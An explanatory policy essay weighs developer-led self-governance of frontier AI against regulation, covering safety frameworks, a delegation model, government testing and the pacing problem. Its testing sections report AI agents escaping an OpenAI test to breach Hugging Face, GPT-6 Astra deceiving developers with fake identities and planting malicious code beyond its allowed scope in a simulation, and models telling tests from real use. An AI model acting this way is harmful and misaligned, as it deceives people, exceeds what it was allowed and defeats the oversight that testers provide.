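# The Case for Developer-Led Self-Governance of Frontier AI

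## What is developer-led self-governance, and who argues for it?

Developer-led self-governance means that the companies training frontier AI write its safety rules, check their own compliance and enforce the rules themselves, alone or together. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers, and the usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Regulation instead draws its authority from a legislature or agency, which can compel a company to act and punish it for refusing, even if the company's managers disagree with the rule.

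Because the frontier moves, a law needs a measurable test of which developers count as frontier developers. Anthropic (2026) offered one in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals to governments released in June. A developer would count if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of training) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This test would cover a few very large companies but not the startups that build products on their models.

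Safety rules involve three tasks, and an argument for giving companies one of them may fail for the others. Someone has to write the rule, for instance that a model able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen must have a filter on biology questions. Someone has to check that the filter works. And someone has to enforce the rule, which in the hard case means keeping a profitable model off the market. The main arrangements on offer divide these tasks differently:

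- A single company publishes its own safety policy, and its own staff apply it.
- Competing developers agree on common practices in an industry forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which several of them agreed in December to coordinate their safety work, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).
- Government brokers a pledge, in which companies make voluntary commitments (public promises that no law required of them), as six companies did in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.
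- The law makes company rules binding, so that the state can penalize a developer for breaking a policy the developer wrote.
- Government sets the goals and licenses competing private regulators to reach them, which proponents call a regulatory market.
- An industry-funded self-regulatory organization (SRO) writes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency supervises it, which is how Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the overseer of American stockbrokers.
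- Under direct regulation, an agency writes the rules, inspects the companies and can forbid a product, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers now govern themselves mostly through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards follow. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They differ in detail but use roughly the same sequence.

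Developer-led self-governance begins with a capability threshold. The developer chooses which kinds of harm to track and sets, for each, a level of ability at which the danger rises sharply. Anthropic's proposal to governments lists four: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set its "High" biological threshold at a model that could meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

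Staff then test the model by asking it technical questions, setting it tasks such as breaking into a practice network, and having specialists try to get dangerous help from it. They often use a copy without safeguards, because safeguards would hide what the model can do. Outsiders may also take part. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that frontier developers have worked on evaluations before release with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. But under a purely voluntary framework, the company invites the outsiders and decides whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold. That decision takes judgment, because no single score settles whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a real laboratory.

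If the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, its framework requires safeguards. Some are meant to prevent misuse, such as filters that block certain requests or limits on who gets access. Others protect the model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy. The company specifies the safeguards in advance, usually in general terms, and its own staff judge whether the ones they have built are good enough.

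The last step is the release decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The company can also rewrite the framework. Anthropic would have the law require each developer to describe how it makes such changes and to name the officer accountable for implementation, but developers would still write their own frameworks.

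The developer decides at every step unless a law or contract gives the decision to someone else. The rival proposals of 2026 are easiest to compare by the step at which each would take the decision away from the developer.

### The argument and its two versions

Advocates of self-governance seldom state the whole case in one place. Its parts fit together like this:

1. Developers know more than any regulator about what their models can do and which safeguards work (expertise).
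2. Developers can revise a safety rule in weeks, while a legislature may need years (speed).
3. A developer can apply one policy wherever it offers its models, while a state's law largely stops at the border (reach).
4. Government rules are hard to change once they exist, so they tend to preserve outdated methods and delay useful products (rigidity).
5. Developers' own interests, in their reputation, their customers' trust and staying out of court, lie close enough to the public's that they will set adequate rules and keep them (incentives).

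Therefore developers, rather than the state, should write, check and enforce the safety rules for frontier AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of what advocates say about expertise and speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs, and he complains that Congress can take several years to act while the technology changes beyond recognition. He still wants binding regulation because he thinks the risks have become clearer. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew quite what form they would take or how to test for them, so a detailed statute would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required disclosure. Now that frontier models pose evident risks to cybersecurity, he thinks lawmakers can write rules that address specific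 dangers.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the complaint about rigidity more bluntly. In remarks quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he called a federal AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, summarized the argument about incentives at the White House in September: "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called this the day's credo.

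Expertise, speed, reach and the state's rigidity are all reasons to let developers write the rules, but they are much weaker reasons to let developers check their own compliance. A company's accountants know its books better than any outsider does, and investors still want an outside audit. On enforcement, a developer is often better placed than a court to withdraw a model, because it can cut off access in every country at once. It cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Even when developers can withdraw a model, managers may not do so if it would cost them revenue and a rival is ready to take the customers. Only the premise about incentives bears on whether they would.

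The argument also overlooks alternatives to governance by companies alone or by a slow, rigid state. A statute could require a developer to follow its own published policy. The developer's engineers would still write the policy, and only enforcement would move outside the company. Someone who believes everything Sacks says about queues could still support that statute.

The case for self-governance has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, developers write, check and enforce the rules themselves. In the weak version, they mainly write the rules, while someone outside the company does the checking and the state can enforce them. The weak version requires far less trust in companies' motives, because an outsider who finds a lax rule or a badly run test can report it to someone with the power to act.

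### Who holds which version in 2026

Hardly anyone defends the strong version in full. The closest proposal is probably one that Sacks described on a podcast in August, for a voluntary industry body that would label AI models much as the Motion Picture Association rates films. According to 张's report *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Sacks said the association had headed off more intrusive government intervention by promoting standards.

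Trump has expressed a similar view, telling reporters after the companies signed the accord, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Journal's *After a packed-out White House lunch, Trump and tech bosses agree* also quotes him as saying that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI". On that view, the state keeps its general power to prosecute crimes but adds no rules specific to frontier AI. The signatories did promise to bring in outside evaluators, so the companies would not do all of the checking themselves.

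His administration's actions have been less consistent than his September praise for self-policing. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressured OpenAI to restrict a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Officials then weighed a regulator modeled on FINRA against Sacks's voluntary body.

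Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly objects to a national regulator, though the evidence is partly secondhand. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg had opposed the idea in a call with Trump in the week of August 17. Another person briefed on the call gave a milder account, saying he did not ask for a reversal and only urged Trump to appoint people who shared his preference for light regulation. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* relayed both accounts, along with an August essay in which Zuckerberg wrote that a policy that slowed a release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. His argument about delay counts against any compulsory review that holds up a release, even one by an industry body, but not against a law that punishes a company afterwards for breaking its own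 policy.

Outside the companies, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for years that inventors should be free to try new things without asking permission first. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies this idea to AI. Thierer would rely mainly on industry standards, codes of conduct and professional norms, with courts, consumer-protection agencies and product recalls dealing with harms after they occur. That leaves rule-writing largely in private hands and enforcement to existing law, so his position is closer to the weak version of self-governance than the phrase "permissionless innovation" might suggest. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, would have government license private bodies to certify developers, who would in return receive protection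 from some lawsuits.

Several leading developers now ask for some binding oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called in writing for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. The three differ on what should happen when that scrutiny finds a problem. Axios added that critics fear rules that entrench the biggest companies.

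OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. It asked Congress for a yearly outside audit of each large developer, enforceable penalties for breaches of safety and reporting duties, and, once CAISI has the staff, a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

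OpenAI also wanted federal law to build on the frontier safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois and to override state laws on the same risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most pro-regulatory bills made little progress. A developer that asks Congress to make such laws national is therefore partly asking for rules it already follows.

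Google's position is in between. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later be required for market access.

Anthropic's written proposals went further than OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote in June that "self-assessment is not enough". Under its framework, each covered developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, certify its compliance every year, and give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's own estimate of the risk. In his essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that they should pass technical testing, and that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that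 fails. Axios understood him to want that power in force from the first day. Anthropic's framework is more tentative. It lists several options for the blocking power, including one that would require the agency to go to court and another that would let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Anthropic also allows that policymakers might begin with something lighter.

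A draft bill that Anthropic later shared privately with congressional offices was narrower again. Politico obtained the text, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarized it. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. Developers could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, although in June Anthropic had opposed any such override unless the federal regime matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its own framework. Ramzanali and Lenhart saw the draft as evidence that self-regulation alone is not a sufficient basis for policy. At the least,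 it is a reason to judge a developer's position by the draft legislation it circulates as well as by its essays. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law and promised to revise the section on state rules. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduced his statement and judged it inadequate.

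## Do developers know what regulators cannot?

Developers' expertise is the best reason to let them write safety rules, but it includes two separate advantages. One is information, such as test results and usage logs, which a legislature can order companies to disclose to inspectors. The other is the trained judgment needed to interpret that information, which is harder for a government to acquire because a legislature cannot order engineers to join the civil service.

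### What stays inside the companies

A developer knows which data it used to train a model, which behavior it rewarded, and which safeguards it tried and dropped. It has new models before anyone outside can test them, and its staff may already use them internally. Its records of customers' requests show how people try to misuse a model and how often the filters stop them. When something goes wrong in an internal test, outsiders often learn of it only if the company tells them.

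*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that most outside assessments rely on public information and released products. Published results rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. If a company reports that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests, readers learn very little unless they know which requests the testers tried.

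Confidential inspection might solve this, but publishing everything would not, because a detailed account of how testers got past a filter would also help attackers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine model internals, training processes and governance records and to interview staff, under rules that protect trade secrets. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such audits. Still, companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to keep inspectors out.

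Developers' own knowledge has gaps too. In July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by AI agents, and OpenAI only later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, a problem for company and government testers alike. Anthropic argued in November that tests built on single prompts and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

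### The pay gap

Skilled staff are harder for a government to obtain than information. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimated that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and noted that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. CAISI, the American testing office, has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At Thomas's rate, the whole budget would pay for about ten engineers.

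But this gap is partly a political choice. Thomas concedes that Congress could exempt a regulator from the federal pay scale and fund it with a charge on industry, but he doubts that it would, which is one of his reasons for preferring a supervised industry body. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in exchange for public service, which intelligence agencies already use to compete with private employers. Britain has chosen to spend more, giving its testing institute about eight times CAISI's budget.

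A regulator also needs fewer experts than a developer, because testing a product takes less knowledge than inventing it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards without having to design cars itself. AI testers have a harder job because an AI system, unlike a car, can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They also lack an agreed method. Associated Press quoted the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who explained that checking whether an AI agent had booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake along the way. To find it, evaluators would need a record of every step the agent took.

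### When should a regulator delegate?

Economists have studied when someone with authority but little information should hand a decision to an expert whose aims differ from their own. Bengt Holmström developed the formal theory from the late 1970s. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares handing over the decision with asking the expert for advice. A simple version of their work applies to a regulator and a developer, though neither economist was writing about AI.

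Suppose a single scale measures how strict a safety rule is. The right level, s, depends on technical facts that the developer knows and the regulator does not. Society's loss is the square of the distance between the level in force and s, so an error of 2 causes four times the loss of an error of 1.

The regulator knows only that s is equally likely to lie anywhere from 2 to 8. Its best guess is the midpoint, 5, and its average loss is the variance of s:

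(8 − 2)² / 12 = 3

The developer knows s exactly but wants a rule that is laxer by some amount b, its bias. If the regulator lets the developer decide, it sets s − b, and the loss is always b². Delegating is therefore better than guessing when b² is less than 3, which means b is less than the standard deviation of s, about 1.73. For example, the regulator should delegate if the bias is 1, because the loss is 1, but would do better to guess if the bias is 2, because the loss is 4.

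It has other options as well:

| Arrangement | Average loss if the bias is 1 | Average loss if the bias is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator guesses | 3 | 3 |
| Regulator asks the developer, then decides | 1.75 | 3 |
| Developer decides | 1 | 4 |
| Developer decides, above the best minimum standard | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| Regulator halves the variance by testing, then decides | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Asking for advice helps less than one might expect, because a developer that wants lax rules has a reason to understate the danger. The regulator knows this, so it can believe only a rough answer. With a bias of 1, the most it can learn is whether s lies above or below 7, and it then sets the rule at 7.5 if above or 4.5 if below. (If s is exactly 7, the developer would like a rule of 6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying.) With a bias of 2, the regulator can't believe any answer and must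 guess, as it would without advice. In this example, if a developer is honest enough to give useful advice, the regulator should simply let the developer decide. This supports self-governance over the common compromise of consulting industry and then discounting some of its advice.

The answer can change once the regulator runs its own tests. If the tests halve the variance to 1.5, the largest tolerable bias falls from 1.73 to about 1.22. Delegation is still better at a bias of 1, though narrowly, but no longer at a bias of 1.5, which gives a loss of 2.25. Even a crude test could make a bias of 1 too large. If the regulator learned only whether s was above or below 5, the remaining range would be 3 and the variance 3²/12, or 0.75, which is less than the loss of 1 from delegating. So the regulator can be much less expert than the developer and still be right to keep the decision.

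A minimum standard limits the damage from bias while leaving the developer some discretion. With a bias of 2, the best minimum is 4. When s is below 6, the developer would prefer a rule lower than 4 but has to set it at 4. When s is above 6, it sets s − 2 as before. The average loss is 2.22, lower than with either full delegation or a guess. But a badly chosen minimum can waste the developer's knowledge. A minimum of 6 would fix the rule at 6 for every value of s, and the average loss would return to 4. Someone outside the company also has to check that the developer meets the minimum and penalize it if it doesn't.

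Two of the model's assumptions favor the developer. The first is that the developer knows s perfectly, but real developers make mistakes about their own AI models. If the developer's estimate of s has an error variance of 1 and its bias is 1, the total loss is 2, which is better than a guess but worse than a decision by a regulator that has halved its variance. The second is that a rule that is too lax is no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which seems wrong for catastrophic risks. If errors of laxity count double, the largest tolerable bias falls from 1.73 to about 1.43.

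Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer. The model is useful mainly because it shifts the question from who knows more, which is clearly developers, to how their bias compares with the uncertainty that the state cannot remove on its own.

### What governments could test in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside Britain's science department, has done the most to remove that uncertainty. In September it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes a test it ran before OpenAI released the model to the public. AISI wanted to know whether the model, when told to complete a cybersecurity exercise, would attack targets outside it. Other language models simulated the whole setting, so no real system was at risk. AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

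In a simulated test, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It completed a software supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Help Net Security reported, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. The test's main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

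A regulator could use a result like this, since it compares several models on one dangerous behavior under stated conditions. But AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test, and it called how to detect entirely new kinds of failure an urgent open question. Even governments with capable testers therefore need companies to report their incidents.

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2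 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

These figures need careful interpretation because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login credentials. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

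AISI had also spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test that every new model passes can't show which is more dangerous, so the institute has to keep building harder ones. Its forecast was wrong, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers would have made a better one.

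The American record is harder to judge. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings, where officials may know things that developers do not, such as which weapons a hostile group is trying to build. Nguyen and colleagues would use government threat intelligence to design better tests.

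CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, so the public cannot tell what most of those evaluations found. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lost the job within days of being hired in April, Associated Press reported. One product of its work, a benchmark developed with the private company Scale AI, did appear in October, after the government had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both useful and harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 percent of the time. Even when a model recognized that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark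 through CAISSI partnership*. The test measures a narrow skill, but Scale and CAISI kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

AISI has produced detailed comparisons of successive models' hacking abilities, so the claim that the state cannot learn what it needs is too strong, at least for hacking. The British and American efforts differ in funding, leadership and willingness to publish, all of which a government controls.

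### Who decides what outsiders may see?

Nguyen and colleagues point out that evaluators in both countries still depend on an invitation from the companies, which usually covers a single release and comes with a non-disclosure agreement. Private evaluators face much the same conditions. Brundage and colleagues noted that these evaluators' contracts are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. In the delegation model, this amounts to letting the developer choose how much uncertainty the regulator can remove.

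Access can also disappear at short notice. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without testing by AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model. AISI still had the expertise it had used to test earlier Anthropic models, but no law entitled it to access this one.

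Governments can also be an obstacle. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that a senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* was published. If the account is right, AISI now has to wait for a less experienced US government tester with about an eighth of AISI's budget.

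A legal right of access would remove the developer's veto, but some facts would remain difficult to verify. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and relies less on the company's statements. They consider the top two levels technically and organizationally out of reach for now, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An auditor today must therefore take some of the company's statements on trust. This calls for humility about what audits can establish, but it hardly justifies going without them.

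### Technical judgments and judgments about acceptable risk

Even if developers and regulators agreed on every technical fact, someone would still have to decide whether to release a model. Suppose they agreed that a new model would speed up vaccine research but also raise the yearly chance of a deadly man-made outbreak by one in 100,000. Engineers are well placed to estimate that increase and to find safeguards that would reduce it, but their training gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. Most of the people at risk would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company.

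Companies already make decisions of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, but released them with additional safeguards. Because the danger was still uncertain, releasing the models was a judgment about how much uncertainty the public should accept.

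This affects the delegation model too. The right level of strictness depends partly on technical facts and partly on how much the public values safety relative to useful products. A developer may know every fact and still have a large bias because its priorities differ from the public's, and hiring better scientists would not reduce that bias.

In practice the two kinds of judgment are hard to separate. For example, no experiment can determine how much help to a novice counts as meaningful under OpenAI's biological threshold. A legislature that set a limit without asking engineers what the safeguards would cost might ban useful models for little gain in safety. Officials need evidence from developers for both tasks, but they can use it without letting developers decide.

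Thomas's proposed industry body would divide the work this way, with technical staff drafting the rules and a board with a majority from outside the industry approving them. Hassabis wanted winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, on such a board, but Thomas thinks its members need good judgment and experience of adversarial oversight more than scientific eminence. Nguyen and colleagues are stricter about money and would bar AI companies from funding the process that defines "safe" and "tested".

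An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it can decide badly or in secret. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead CAISI to soften findings that embarrass the industry. Citizens have no way to object to a company's or government's release decision if they cannot see the test results or the standard behind it.

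## Can law keep pace with frontier AI?

Even a government with excellent testers might act too late, because a statute written for today's models could end up governing very different ones. When a technology changes faster than the law, lawyers call the resulting gap the pacing problem.

### Why law falls behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave two reasons why law falls behind technology in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Lawmakers tend to write statutes as if the technology would stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. Better drafting can help with static statutes, for instance by ordering an agency to review a threshold every year, but it helps less if the agency needs five years to finish the review.

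Thierer would fill the gap with soft law, meaning guidance and standards that influence companies without binding them. *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), which he wrote with Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Huddleston Skees, describes how American agencies already relied on workshops, guidance and agreed best practices in place of formal rules. NIST, the federal standards institute, took this approach to AI with a risk management framework that it published in January 2023 and extended to generative AI in July 2024. It could move at that pace partly because no company has to follow the framework. Soft law can help agencies write rules faster, but it does not help them enforce those rules.

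Waiting until the dangers are clear makes a technology harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society could still change the technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew which tests a statute should require, fits the early stage of this Collingridge dilemma. An example of the late stage is Anthropic's complaint, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that officials were recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

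Developers face the same dilemma. A company that writes its framework before it understands a danger will miss it too, and by the time it does understand, withdrawing the model means losing customers. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out wrong. For frontier AI, that supports releasing a model in stages rather than to everyone at once, and keeping it on the company's own servers rather than releasing its weights, but it doesn't settle who should make those decisions.

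### Are American agencies too slow?

US federal agencies make most binding rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments, answering the significant ones and issuing a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. Thomas McGarity of the University of Texas argued in the *Duke Law Journal* in 1992 that this process had ossified. Judges demanded increasingly thorough justifications, presidents had a White House office review costs and benefits, and Congress required further analyses. Agencies responded, he thought, by avoiding new rules, leaving old ones unrevised and turning to informal guidance.

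Workplace safety fits his description well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. It reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the standards took more than seven years on average to issue, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

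Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for the same pattern more widely and mostly didn't find it. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they found that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from issuing many rules relatively quickly. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) covered rulemaking at the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 and found mixed and fairly weak evidence of serious or widespread ossification.

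Both findings can be true. Many federal rules are routine, such as the bird-hunting seasons the Interior Department sets every year, and hardly anyone sues over them. A rule that could keep a frontier model off the market would be more like a workplace standard that a large industry opposes. A count of finished rules also leaves out rules an agency never attempted because it expected a fight. So a regulator that had to use the ordinary procedure for every technical change would probably be slow, but Congress could give it a quicker one, for example by letting it issue interim rules and take comments afterwards.

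Sometimes law is late because lawmakers did not want it. Ramzanali and Lenhart recall that a federal advisory committee recommended basic privacy principles in 1973. Congress applied them to federal agencies the next year but not to businesses, which it later covered with narrow laws, one sector or scandal at a time. Ramzanali and Lenhart call such gaps "regulatory debt", because officials who face a new technology must then rely on statutes written for something else. States have been quicker on frontier AI, and California passed its frontier safety statute within a year.

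### The European timetable

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on April 21, 2021. Its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, which was 1,929 days later. For comparison, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, the European interval contains

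1,929 / 196 ≈ 9.8 doublings

or roughly a 900-fold increase. If the best model of April 2021 could manage a task of one minute, the trend would put the best model of August 2026 at about 15 hours.

The EU AI Act's drafters could not have known in 2021 what it would have to govern. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers agreed on such rules only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

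But nearly ten doublings makes European law look slower than it was, because that count runs from the first proposal to the last enforcement power. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, about six doublings after the proposal. Developers' duties began a year later, and legislators gave developers another year before the Commission could impose fines. The duties began 976 days, or five doublings, after ChatGPT's release.

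Task length isn't a measure of danger either. Better models don't necessarily make a rule obsolete, since a duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to strong and weak models alike. The Act also lets the Commission change the training-computation threshold for the strictest duties without a new statute.

European lawmakers have since postponed another part of the Act, the duties for high-risk uses such as software that ranks job applicants. These were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline, moved them to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already need safety approval, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay left the rules for frontier developers in place because the postponed duties concern particular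 uses.

The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, which supports the complaint that law moves slowly. But the amendment delaying part of the Act took only about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, compared with more than three years to pass the Act itself.

### How quickly do developers revise their own rules?

Developers have revised their frontier safety frameworks faster than the European Union passed its AI Act, though seldom within weeks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and a second version 13 months later. It made smaller revisions in March and May 2025 and rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. OpenAI published its first version, labeled a beta, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025.

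| Change | Days | Doublings at METR's 196-day rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 1,198 | 6.1 |
| OpenAI's framework, from first version to second | 484 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's policy, from first version to second | 392 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind's framework, from first version to second | 263 | 1.3 |
| EU delay of high-risk duties, from proposal to entry into force | 250 | 1.3 |
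| Anthropic's policy, from March to May 2025 | 44 | 0.2 |

The comparison is rough, because the European figures measure how long lawmakers took to finish a change, while the company figures measure how long a version stayed in use. A company may have had no reason to revise sooner. Still, frontier models changed a good deal between versions of a framework, so developers have a pacing problem too.

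The quickest change in the table loosened a security standard that Anthropic was about to apply. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the standard to exclude theft of the model's weights by sophisticated insiders. The 2026 rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company can revise its policy without anyone's permission, so anyone who counts quick revision as an advantage of self-governance has to accept that the company may loosen rules as well as tighten them.

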